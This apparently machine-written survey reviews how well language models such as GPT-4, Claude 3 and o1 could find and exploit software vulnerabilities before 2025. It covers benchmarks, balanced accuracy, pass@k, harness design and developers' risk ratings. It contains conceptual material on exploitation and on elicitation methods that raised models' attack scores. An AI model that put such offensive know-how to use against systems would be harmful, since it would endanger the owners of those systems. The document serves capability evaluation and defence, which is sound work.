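# What General-Purpose Language Models Could Do in Offensive Cybersecurity Before 2025

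## The models, the tasks and how success was measured

Offensive cybersecurity is the work of finding flaws in software and using them to make a computer do something its owner did not intend. Criminals and intelligence services do this to break into systems, while security companies do it with permission to find the flaws before attackers do. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text and code to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write software and hold a conversation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers, companies and government institutes began to test how much offensive work these models could do.

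Researchers tested a fairly small number of models up to the end of 2024. GPT-3.5 powered the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI followed it with GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4 Turbo that November and GPT-4o in May 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3 all appeared in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, differed slightly in that it was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

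These models are general-purpose, meaning that their makers trained them to handle all kinds of language and code. The term excludes machine-learning detectors such as VulDeePecker, which learn from labelled examples of safe and unsafe code and have no other use. It also excludes fuzzers, which run other programs repeatedly on random or altered inputs until something breaks. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) cites a Microsoft leaderboard on which the best specialised detector had an accuracy below 70% and raised false alarms on more than 30% of safe code.

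### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the two catalogues

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen official definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and most describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to produce a specific unwanted effect.

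The buffer overflow is the classic case. A program might reserve space in memory, called a buffer, for a sixteen-character name, then copy in whatever the user types without checking its length. If the user types twenty characters, the last four overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer. This may have no visible effect, or it may crash the program if the program needed the overwritten value. If that value records whether the user is an administrator, the user has changed it. The missing length check is the vulnerability, and a name whose last four characters do something useful to the attacker is the exploit.

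Real cases are often harder to see. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks up a position in a piece of text by subtracting one from the text's length. If the text is empty, its length is zero, and the program accesses position minus one, just before the start of the buffer. Adding one check fixes this. To notice the flaw, a reader has to find the relevant lines, understand that a user can make the text empty, and connect the two facts. The vulnerable and repaired versions look almost the same, which matters a good deal for scores.

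Both examples are memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let a program read or write memory it should not. They are common in C and C++, which leave memory checks to the programmer, and rare in languages like Python, which check automatically. *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls them a serious risk to national security and critical infrastructure, and recommends moving to memory-safe languages as the most comprehensive remedy.

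Security professionals keep two public catalogues, CVE and CWE. CVE lists individual known vulnerabilities. According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each publicly disclosed vulnerability in the catalogue gets one record, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same issue. CWE lists types of weakness. An out-of-bounds write, the mistake in the sixteen-character example, is CWE-787, and thousands of CVE records can point to that one type. *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains CWE, counts over 900 weaknesses, arranged in a four-level hierarchy from abstract to very specific. A test that requires the exact entry is therefore harder than one that accepts its broader parent.

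A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once it is public, it becomes a one-day vulnerability (or "n-day", as TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* notes), and attackers can still use it against machines that run the unpatched version. A language model tested on a one-day can have help that is unavailable for a zero-day, because the evaluator can give it a public description of the flaw and the model may have seen a full write-up in training.

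### From answering questions to attacking a system

"Can a model hack?" covers several tasks that ask for very different things. In rough order of demand they run as follows.

| Task | What the model must deliver | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about security | A choice from a list | It matches the answer key |
| Judge a function | "Vulnerable" or "safe" | It matches the label |
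| Name the weakness | A CWE type | It matches the label, exactly or nearly |
| Locate the cause | The lines at fault | They match an expert's account or the real fix |
| Trigger a crash | An input | The program crashes |
| Build an exploit | An input or program with a chosen effect | The effect occurs |
| Chain steps against a system | A series of actions, each relying on the one before | The model reaches a hidden string or takes control of the target |

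The order is not strict. A fuzzer triggers crashes without locating or naming the flaw, so a model with the right tools may well crash a program that it would have misjudged by reading the code. Still, the lower half of the table is a different kind of work, because an exploit must make the program fail in a particular way rather than just crash. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe this stage as often the hardest part of an attack and say that finding a flaw in a high-value target and writing the exploit for it can take years. Chaining adds to the difficulty because every step must succeed. If an attack needs five steps and the attacker has an 80% chance of completing each, the whole attack succeeds only about 33% of the time.

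### Why quiz scores say little about doing

Multiple-choice tests are easy to run and mark, and the leading models did very well on most of them. For *SecQA*, Liu (2023) had GPT-4 write questions from a single computer-security textbook. One question is why a company would set up a guest wireless network, and the correct answer is to give visitors a separate, secure connection. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 98% or higher, though Liu acknowledged that a test written by GPT-4 might be a poor measure of that model's ability.

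*CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024) was the more careful effort. GPT-3.5 drafted its 10,000 questions from standards, books and research papers, and human experts spent over 200 hours checking them. On a subset of 80 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo each scored 96.25%. People with security experience, working without notes, averaged about 72%, and the best of them scored 88.75%. Tihanyi and colleagues disqualified two other participants, who had no security experience but scored 87.5% and 83.75%, about level with the strongest professionals, by copying answers from GPT-3.5. It's hard to believe that copying answers made them able to break into a system, so a high score on this test seems to be weak evidence of offensive skill.

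WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, was harder. About two thirds of the 2,225 questions in one version concern finding vulnerabilities and preparing exploits, including some that require reading low-level machine code. GPT-4 got 51.8% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Li and colleagues caution that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would want, but one with a high score may still be unable to put its knowledge together into a working sequence of steps. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a test suite from Meta, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of all three quizzes, which they say measure how well a model retrieves information but not what it can do.

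GPT-4 Turbo answered 96.25% of CyberMetric's 80 questions correctly, but it scored only 52.9% when Steenhoek and colleagues asked it whether real C and C++ functions were vulnerable, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The quizzes are no longer useful even for ranking models. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) found that leading models had perfect or near-perfect scores on the same 80 questions.

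### One answer, many attempts, or an agent

The same model can look weak or strong depending on how the evaluator runs it. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends one prompt and marks one answer, so the main thing to vary is the wording of the prompt. Ullah and colleagues tried 17 templates. They included solved examples in some, asked for step-by-step reasoning in some, and told the model in some that it was a security expert. A single answer is also a noisy measurement, since all eight models in that study gave different answers between runs on at least one test.

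An evaluator can instead let the model try the same task many times from scratch and count the best result. Or the evaluator can place the model in a harness, software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. A model that works this way is called an agent. It can change its approach after a failed attempt, which a model starting from scratch each time cannot do. This suits most capture-the-flag tests, which are hacking puzzles where the solver must obtain a hidden string (the "flag"). The effort put into prompts, tools and attempts is called elicitation, and much of the disagreement over scores from this period is about how much elicitation was enough.

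### Two measures and their traps

For yes-or-no judgements, plain accuracy misleads. Take 100 functions of which 10 are vulnerable. A model that answers "safe" every time is right 90% of the time and has found nothing. Balanced accuracy removes this reward by scoring the two groups separately and averaging:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{vulnerable functions judged correctly}}{\text{all vulnerable functions}} + \frac{\text{safe functions judged correctly}}{\text{all safe functions}}\right)$$

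The model that always answers "safe" now gets (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, the same as random guessing would average. A model that correctly labels 6 of the 10 vulnerable functions and 63 of the 90 safe ones gets (60% + 70%)/2 = 65%.

Steenhoek and colleagues chose balanced accuracy over the more common F1 score because F1 can favour models that label code vulnerable too often. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws that the model finds. On a test set that is half vulnerable and half safe, a model that always raises the alarm scores an F1 of 67% without any skill. Balanced accuracy, however, does not reflect how rare vulnerable code is in practice. If the 65% model above were run on 10,000 functions of which 10 are vulnerable, it would find 6 of them and raise about 3,000 false alarms.

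For repeated attempts the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, then it fails k times running with probability (1−p)^k, and so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

The formula applies to a single task and is easy to misuse on an average across tasks, because a larger k helps only with tasks that the model sometimes solves. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also has an average success rate of 10%, and more attempts will not raise it. Real test sets fall between this case and one in which every task is equally hard for the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI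 paper that brought the measure into wide use, tested a programming model called Codex, which solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard for Codex, twenty attempts at each would have been enough to solve practically all of them.

Chen and colleagues also warn against putting an observed success rate straight into the formula, because the result is biased. Their remedy is to run n attempts, count the c successes, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts from the n would include at least one success:

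$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If one of ten runs succeeds, the standard pass@k estimator puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts at 50%, while the shortcut 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.1 and k = 5, gives 41%. Neither formula fits an agent that learns from its failures within a run, because its attempts are not independent.

### What a crash or a flag proves

Pass@k scores depend on having a way to identify the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With a hundred attempts per problem, and the model's own confidence as the only guide to the best one, the figure rose to 44.5%. It rose to 77.5% when the researchers ran all hundred programs and kept any that passed the tests, so most of the gain came from having a checker.

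Attackers can often check whether an attempt worked. Someone trying to crash a program, for example, can run a copy of it and see whether it crashes. But if a model calls a function vulnerable in 60 answers out of 100, that majority doesn't confirm that the function is vulnerable.

A crash or a captured flag is better evidence of a model's ability than a correct "yes". A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time, and even a right answer can rest on a wrong reason. Ullah and colleagues found that models often gave the wrong explanation for vulnerabilities they had correctly spotted. A model is very unlikely to guess a flag, because it is a long hidden string. But a crash does not show that an attacker could do anything useful with the flaw, and a model may remember a flag, or the solution that leads to it, from a write-up in its training data, a problem called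 contamination. Bhatt and colleagues guarded against this by generating most of their test programs at random. They also paired each program with a working solution, so that no model could fail merely because the task was impossible.

A captured flag shows that a model could do the task with the tools and number of attempts it was given. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill, or it may have lacked a debugger, a second attempt or a better prompt.

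## Three readings of the low scores

In 2023 and 2024, language models did badly on most tests that required real offensive work rather than quiz answers. Some researchers concluded that the models lacked the ability. Others thought the tests kept the models from showing what they could do. The developers mostly held that their models had some offensive skill, but too little to change much for real attackers. Several of the researchers below hold more than one of these views.

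### The models lacked the ability

The earliest evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023. The company hired outside cybersecurity experts to test whether GPT-4 could help find, assess and exploit vulnerabilities. They found that it could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, but that it "performed poorly at building exploits" for them. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was no improvement on existing tools for scouting a target, exploiting a flaw or moving through a network, and was worse than those tools at finding new vulnerabilities. It did help with some supporting tasks in an attack, such as drafting phishing emails and summarising data.

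The experts judged real tasks, so their finding avoids the problems of yes-or-no questions, but OpenAI gave no number of tasks and no success rate. It blamed GPT-4's small context window and its tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up. Ullah and colleagues list GPT-4's context window as 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, from March 2024, describes tests of Claude 3 Opus with a window of 200,000. Opus still made no meaningful progress on expert-level vulnerability and exploit tasks unless the evaluators gave it hints, so the small context window was probably not the main obstacle.

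A more general argument is that models respond to how code looks and often fail to work out what it does. Ullah and colleagues found that renaming a variable or function, which doesn't change how the program runs, could turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. They concluded that models must improve further before they can serve as general security assistants.

Steenhoek and colleagues propose that models score poorly because they learn mostly from the text of programs and see little data about what happens when a program runs, such as the values its variables take. If the training data lacks that information, a bigger model trained on more of the same text is unlikely to learn it. They point out that newer models had improved steadily at mathematics and at writing code, while their scores for detecting vulnerabilities stayed close to chance. When the researchers marked where a program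 checked for null pointers, some models made fewer mistakes about those checks but hardly got better at judging whether the code was vulnerable.

Steenhoek and colleagues therefore doubt that scale alone will solve the problem, and suggest that it may take a fundamental change in training. They chose their models by March 2024, before o1 existed, but in their conclusion they name o1-style reasoning models as a promising approach, along with extra context or scaffolding.

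### The tests hid the ability

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, thought evaluators were setting unrealistically hard tasks. Their main example was CYBERSECEVAL 2, from which Bhatt and colleagues had concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. In its memory-safety tests, a model received a program's whole source code and had to reply with a single input that would make the program fail, in a format that left no room for reasoning. Human researchers instead form a guess, run the program, look at what happens and try again.

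Glazunov and Brand proposed five principles for a fairer test:

- let the model reason at length
- let it interact with the program
- give it specialised tools, such as a debugger
- check its answers automatically
- let it explore different ideas in separate attempts

When Glazunov and Brand built a harness like this, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer-overflow tests rose from the published 0.05 to 0.71 with one attempt and 1.00 with ten. The same model did so much better with tools that a lack of ability can't explain the 0.05. Glazunov and Brand worried that evaluators using a restrictive test might overlook a breakthrough.

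Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about detection in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. (This is a different Li from the one behind the WMDP benchmark.) They think the security community wrongly accepted three beliefs: that models detect vulnerabilities no better than chance, that they can't tell vulnerable code from its repaired version, and that larger models are hardly any better than smaller ones. They attribute all three beliefs to tests that leave out the surrounding program.

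Li and colleagues give the example of a repaired function that requests memory through a helper function. GPT-4o was shown only the repaired function, not the helper's code. It answered "vulnerable", reasoning that the request might fail and leave the program using an empty pointer. The label was "safe", because the helper shuts the program down whenever a request fails. Li and colleagues say that even human experts could not judge such code reliably.

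Missing context can also inflate a score, when a model gets credit for flagging a harmless line. The scores are therefore unreliable in both directions, and we can't conclude that every model was better than its score.

Even with context supplied, the best model Li and colleagues tested was 67% accurate, well above chance but not reliable. That model was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, so its result is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done in 2023. Most of the false alarms on repaired code came from faulty reasoning, typically a wrong conclusion that the repair was incomplete. Letting models reason five times longer added only about 5% to accuracy. Missing context seems to explain part of the low scores, and weak reasoning a good deal of the rest.

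Some evaluators said their own results might be too low. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two governments' AI safety institutes, tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period before its release. They warned that the results might understate the model's ability because they had spent much less than it would have cost to have a person do the tasks.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a more striking case, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran an early version of o1 on a varied set of long computer tasks. In a basic harness, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After METR adapted the harness, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, it did about as well as people with two hours per attempt. Even then, METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including cases where o1 failed to use its tools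 correctly. The result shows how much a harness can change a score, but it doesn't measure o1's ability to attack systems, because the tasks were not a hacking test.

### The ability was real but narrow

On the third reading, models could handle short tasks and sometimes exploit known flaws, but this gave attackers little they did not already have. The developers' formal ratings come closest to this view. OpenAI rates each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in several risk categories, including cybersecurity. Anthropic assigns one AI Safety Level (ASL) to the model as a whole, and ASL-3 requires stronger safeguards than ASL-2. The table draws on the *o1 System Card*, the *Claude 3 Model Card* and its October 2024 addendum, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*.

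| Model | Rating | Cybersecurity result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | ASL-2 | Below the ASL-3 threshold on expert-level tasks |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Low | Solved 19% of high-school, 0% of university and 1% of professional CTF tasks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | ASL-2 | Below the thresholds on CTF tasks |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Low | Solved 50%, 25% and 16% at the same three levels |
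| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | ASL-3 safeguards not required | Better than before on some types of CTF task |
| o1, December 2024 | Low | Solved 46%, 13% and 13% |

OpenAI gave essentially the same reason for GPT-4o and o1. It wrote that o1 "does not sufficiently advance real-world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" to count as a medium risk. Both models were rated "Low", even though the share of professional tasks solved rose from 1% for GPT-4o to 13% for o1. Some of that rise may come from changes in the test, since o1 had 12 attempts at each task and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, while GPT-4o had 10 attempts and 30 rounds. OpenAI also left the high-school tasks, where its models did best, out of its risk assessment.

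Oddly, o1 solved a smaller share of the university tasks than its preview version. OpenAI attributes this largely to the preview's better instruction-following. If so, the score depends on things other than hacking skill. OpenAI also says that its risk evaluations give only a lower bound on capability.

According to OpenAI, GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and could correct mistakes in its code, but it then stuck with a failing strategy, missed a key insight, carried out its plan badly, or printed files so large that they filled its context window. A better harness could have cut those files short, but it's less clear that one could have supplied the missing insight.

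Anthropic set its threshold for Claude 3 Opus in advance. To reach it, Opus had to succeed at least 20% of the time in at least two of six classes of expert-level task, and security experts had to judge that the successful runs showed a researcher's intuition. Opus scored 30% on one task. The experts were not concerned, because Opus had needed substantial hints and the test assumed that the attacker had already reached the difficult last step.

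Anthropic's account of these runs can support all three readings. Without hints, Opus kept trying generic exploits and misread code that was meant to confuse an inexperienced researcher. With detailed hints about the structure of the exploit, it could often write a script that needed only a few corrections to work. Anthropic thought better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures.

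Glazunov and Brand also partly shared this view. They tested Google's own Gemini 1.5 models as well as OpenAI's, and showed how much a harness could improve the results. They still thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. A benchmark task always contains a bug that the solver knows how to reach, whereas much of the work in a large real system is finding the right place to look.

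"No major change for attackers" was a reasonable judgement in 2024, but it went beyond what the tests measured. The ratings record whether a model crossed a threshold that its own developer had set, and none of the tests measured what criminals could do with the model. A model can also help an attacker without doing anything new. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023, when it wrote that GPT-4 might continue to lower the cost of certain steps in a successful attack.

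### The questions that divide them

The best way to separate these readings is to change one thing at a time. If the same model scores much higher on a better test, the old test understated its ability. The old model was probably weaker if a newer one scores much higher on the same test. Few studies from the period made either comparison without changing something else, which leaves five questions.

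- Does near-chance detection show weak models or bad questions? The example of the hidden helper shows that some questions were unfair. But Steenhoek and colleagues also tried simple functions of about 25 lines, which should need much less context, and balanced accuracy still ranged from only 42% to 67% across models.

- Were mistakes about memory a failure of reasoning or a lack of tools? Some of these mistakes involve arithmetic that a person would do with a calculator. Steenhoek and colleagues fault GPT-4 for warning that a calculation could overflow a 32-bit integer. By their own account the largest case is 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, which is about 8.6 billion, while such an integer holds at most about 4.3 billion. They seem to have dropped the leading digit of the answer. GPT-4's warning could be wrong for some other reason, but the slip shows how easily people get this wrong too.

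- Did successful exploits depend on a description of the flaw? Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* reports on tests by computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. GPT-4 could exploit known vulnerabilities when it had the CVE description, but it succeeded only 7% of the time when it had to find the flaw as well. If this holds generally, the models of 2024 threatened unpatched machines much more than fully updated ones.

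- Did longer attacks fail for want of a better harness? METR's work with o1 suggests that many failures in long tasks had little to do with the difficulty of the task. But a model that won't abandon a failing strategy may do no better with more tools and more time.

- Did the low scores foretell anything about later systems? OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* still gave a Low rating in January 2025. By that August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) had dropped the high-school tasks as too easy to be informative. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, then found that GPT-5 beat 93% of the human competitors in one of the year's hardest events. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, released 15 months after o1 received its Low. The scores of 2024 clearly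 did not mark a lasting limit. Whether they were a fair measure of the models of 2024 is a separate matter, because both the models and the harnesses changed in between.

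## Finding vulnerabilities in source code

Near-chance scores at judging whether a single function is vulnerable are evidence of poor ability only if the function contains enough information for a correct answer. A model can also answer correctly without identifying the flaw, so a correct answer alone does not show that it can find vulnerabilities.

### Two versions of the same function

Steenhoek and colleagues tested 14 models on 386 vulnerable functions from real C and C++ projects and the repaired version of each, for a total of 772 functions averaging 168 lines. The functions came from SVEN, a small dataset that its makers checked by hand. The researchers gave the models one function at a time and tried seven prompting methods. The simplest only asked whether the function was vulnerable. Others added solved examples, pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, or explanations drawn from CVE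 reports.

No model reached 55% balanced accuracy with any prompt. StarCoder2, an openly available model for code, did best at 54.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 52.9%, GPT-3.5 scored 51.8%, and the weakest models scored 50.9%. Steenhoek and colleagues found no correlation between a model's size and its score. StarCoder2 was trained on more than twice as much code as the original StarCoder but scored only 2.3 points higher. Further training on a large set of labelled vulnerabilities also did little to improve a smaller version of StarCoder2.

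StarCoder2 came out slightly ahead of GPT-4 Turbo at finding vulnerabilities, which is odd because GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.1% of a standard set of programming problems and StarCoder2 solved 46.3%. This fits Steenhoek and colleagues' doubts about scale, but the vulnerability test may be at fault.

The pairs give a clearer picture than the averages. Let r be the share of pairs in which a model judges both versions correctly, w the share in which it gets both wrong, and s the share in which it gives both versions the same verdict. In a same-verdict pair exactly one of the two answers is right, so

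$$\text{balanced accuracy} = r + \frac{s}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-w}{2}$$

GPT-4 Turbo classified both versions of a function correctly in 18.9% of pairs and both incorrectly in 13.7%. In the remaining 67.4%, it gave both versions the same answer, so it was right about one of them. Adding half of that share to the 18.9% gives 52.6%, close to the reported 52.9%. Guessing at random on each function would get both right in 25% of pairs, get both wrong in 25%, and give the same answer for both in 50%.

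GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict on both versions of the code far more often than random guessing would, so in most pairs the repair made no difference to its answer. Its small lead over 50% comes entirely from the pairs where its two verdicts differed. It got about 73 of these the right way round and 53 the wrong way round. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

The same calculation for StarCoder2 gives 47.8%, well below its reported 54.5%. Steenhoek and colleagues may have taken the two results from different prompts, but the best score in the study seems unreliable either way.

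### How much the prompt matters

Ullah and colleagues built SecLLMHolmes, an automated test suite with 228 pieces of code. They wrote 48 short programs by hand, took 30 excerpts from real projects, and made 150 altered programs to see which changes would mislead a model. Their prompts named the type of flaw to look for.

One handwritten program replaces certain characters with longer codes. It reserves room for four characters of output per character of input, but one of the codes is five characters long, so the output can overrun its buffer. The researchers gave GPT-4 each of three prompts about this program ten times, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. GPT-4 was right eight times out of ten when the prompt called it a helpful assistant, twice when the prompt called it a security expert, and never when the prompt gave it no role. With the same three prompts,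 the chat version of PaLM 2, Google's model of the time, called the program vulnerable every time, even after the researchers had repaired it.

Better prompts made a large difference on the handwritten programs. GPT-4 judged 27 of the 48 correctly (56%) with the simplest prompt and 43 (89.5%) with its best prompts, which included solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. The higher score somewhat overstates GPT-4's ability, because the researchers chose the best of 17 prompts after seeing the results on the same programs, and the solved examples showed the same type of flaw as the question. Even so, GPT-4 was probably not just guessing.

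The skill did not carry over to real code. Ullah and colleagues used 15 CVEs from 2023, published after the models' training data ended, and found that solved examples no longer helped. Li and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on missing context, reported that GPT-4 judged both versions correctly in 13% of these cases, or two out of 15. Random guessing would get about four. The sample is very small, but it matters for the argument about context, because GPT-4 did badly even though Ullah and colleagues had kept the functions in the same file that called the vulnerable one or that it called.

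Ullah and colleagues also report that changing names or adding library functions led to wrong answers in 26% of cases for PaLM 2 and 17% for GPT-4. These figures reflect more than trivial edits. The researchers made 84 programs with trivial edits, such as extra spaces, random function names or code that never runs. None of these edits turned a right answer into a wrong one with GPT-4's best prompt containing solved examples, but 12 did with a step-by-step prompt that had no solved examples.

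More misleading edits caused errors even with the better prompt. One set of edits added a function to vulnerable programs that normally makes dangerous input safe, but used it in a way that fixed nothing. GPT-4's answers changed from right to wrong on five of the nine programs. A hurried human reviewer might make the same mistake, but one who followed the data through the program, which is most of the job, would not.

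### Older detectors and unreliable labels

A language model can be unreliable at finding vulnerabilities and still do better than the alternatives. In *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built VulBench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag programs and functions from real projects, with human-checked labels. They compared 16 language models with three older machine-learning detectors and three static analysers, which look for flaws in code without running it. Several language models beat the machine-learning detectors, and GPT-4 did particularly well on the capture-the-flag programs.

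The older detectors were easy to beat. The best of them had an F1 score of 0.375 on the capture-the-flag programs and 0.429 on the real functions. A program that labelled every function vulnerable would score above 0.429 on any test set in which more than about 27% of the functions were vulnerable. Gao and colleagues show that general-purpose models had overtaken weak specialised detectors, but not that the models were reliable.

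The older detectors had often scored much higher on the datasets their developers used, partly because of bad data. In most large datasets, a function is labeled vulnerable if a security fix changed it. But programmers often rename variables or tidy up nearby code in the same fix, so harmless functions are mislabeled. Many datasets also contain copies of the same function. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a detector can get the right answer through memorization.

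*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a cleaner dataset called PrimeVul. *SECVULEVAL* (Ahmed, Harzevili and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper's figures for duplicates in two widely used datasets, 12.7% in Big-Vul and 18.9% in CVEFixes. PrimeVul has no duplicates, and it splits training from test data by date so that a detector can't learn from code written after the test code. *SECVULEVAL* reports that models which had looked good on earlier datasets were nearly random on PrimeVul.

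General-purpose models also did badly on PrimeVul. According to figures that Li and colleagues quote, even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 judged both the vulnerable and the patched version correctly in only 12.9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 in 6.2%. Random guessing got 22.7%. GPT-4 called both versions vulnerable in 54% of pairs.

Wrong labels can't be the main reason for the low scores, because cleaner labels brought scores down. About 94% of the labels are correct in SVEN, the dataset Steenhoek and colleagues used, so a perfect detector would still score about 94%. Label errors therefore explain only about 6 of the 47 percentage points between GPT-4 Turbo's 52.9% and a perfect score.

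### What a lone function leaves out

In the earlier example of the hidden helper, a model needed to see code that the function calls, but sometimes it needs to see the code that calls the function. Suppose a function copies text into a buffer without checking the length. The program is safe if every caller checks the length first and vulnerable if even one doesn't, though the function itself is identical in both cases.

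According to Ahmed and colleagues' summary, *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse and Böhme, 2024) found that identifying most C and C++ vulnerabilities requires information from outside the function, such as another function's code, a data type's definition, or a variable shared across the program. Risse and Böhme also found that detectors with high scores may have learned features unrelated to the flaw.

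The objection is somewhat weaker against matched pairs. If a programmer repaired a flaw by adding a check inside the function, that check is in the code the model is given. But the model can't tell whether the function has some other problem. The label "safe" means only that the programmer repaired the one known flaw. A model that flags a different problem is marked wrong, perhaps unfairly, and the yes-or-no score doesn't show how often this happens.

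Li and colleagues tried to address both difficulties. They tested 13 models on 400 pairs. Along with the target function, they gave the models the code of the functions it calls, down to two levels, as well as type definitions and shared variables. In the dataset they drew the pairs from, this context averaged about 13,200 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for the function itself. They used GPT-4o to compare each model's explanation with the known cause of the flaw.

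The researchers also changed the scoring. If a model correctly flagged a vulnerable function but gave the wrong cause, they counted a miss. If it flagged repaired code, they counted a false alarm only when it reported the flaw that the programmer had fixed. When it reported something else, they told it to ignore that issue and look again, up to four times.

Without context and with ordinary scoring, most of the models were 50% to 55% accurate, which agrees with Steenhoek and colleagues. With context and the new scoring, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% and smaller models about 60%. Most of the improvement was in precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which rose from just over 0.5 to nearly 0.8 for the largest models. Recall, the share of vulnerabilities that a model finds, stayed at about 0.5 or below.

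DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model released in late December 2024, also had a precision close to 0.8, so high precision did not require the reasoning models of 2025.

It's unclear how much of the gain came from context. The prompts also described the type of flaw and marked the suspect lines, which helps a lot. The new scoring raises precision almost by definition, because it doesn't penalize alarms about unrelated problems, and it lowers recall by counting lucky guesses as misses. Li and colleagues supplied the functions that the target calls, but not the ones that call it. In the buffer example above, the prompt would still not show whether the callers check the length. The researchers partly made up for this by marking the function's inputs that were irrelevant to the flaw.

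The new setup revealed differences between models that the old test had hidden. On bare functions, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. With context and the stricter check on explanations, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones. This helps explain the near-tie between GPT-4 Turbo and StarCoder2, since their scores on bare functions were probably a poor measure of which was better at security work.

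In practice, nobody marks the suspect lines in advance. Ahmed and colleagues instead ran the same model in several roles, in which it listed possible flaws, requested code from outside the function up to three times, gave a verdict and then checked it. The best of five models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. On a sample of 300 functions, it flagged 75.6% of the vulnerable ones, but only 41.9% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. Picking functions at random would have been nearly as precise, since about 40% of the sample was vulnerable. These figures give a balanced accuracy of about 53%, roughly what GPT-4 Turbo had scored on SVEN.

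One reason may be that the models often failed to identify the other code they needed to see. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified 41% of the type definitions it needed, 37% of the outside functions and 35% of the shared variables and similar global definitions. The other four models identified fewer of all three. GPT-4.1 wrote the answer key for this part with access to the repair, and a manual check found the key right about 83% of the time, but the shortfall is too large for errors in the key to explain. The models also did better on short functions. The vulnerable functions that Claude detected had a median length of 33 lines, compared with 71 for those it missed.

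### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Ahmed and colleagues also read the models' explanations. They counted an alarm as fully correct only if the model pointed to the vulnerable lines and gave the right reason, though they allowed some extra lines. By this standard, 15.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's alarms were correct, compared with 41.9% when they judged only the verdict. So in nearly two thirds of the cases where it correctly called a function vulnerable, it had not identified the actual flaw. The proportion for GPT-4.1 was about the same.

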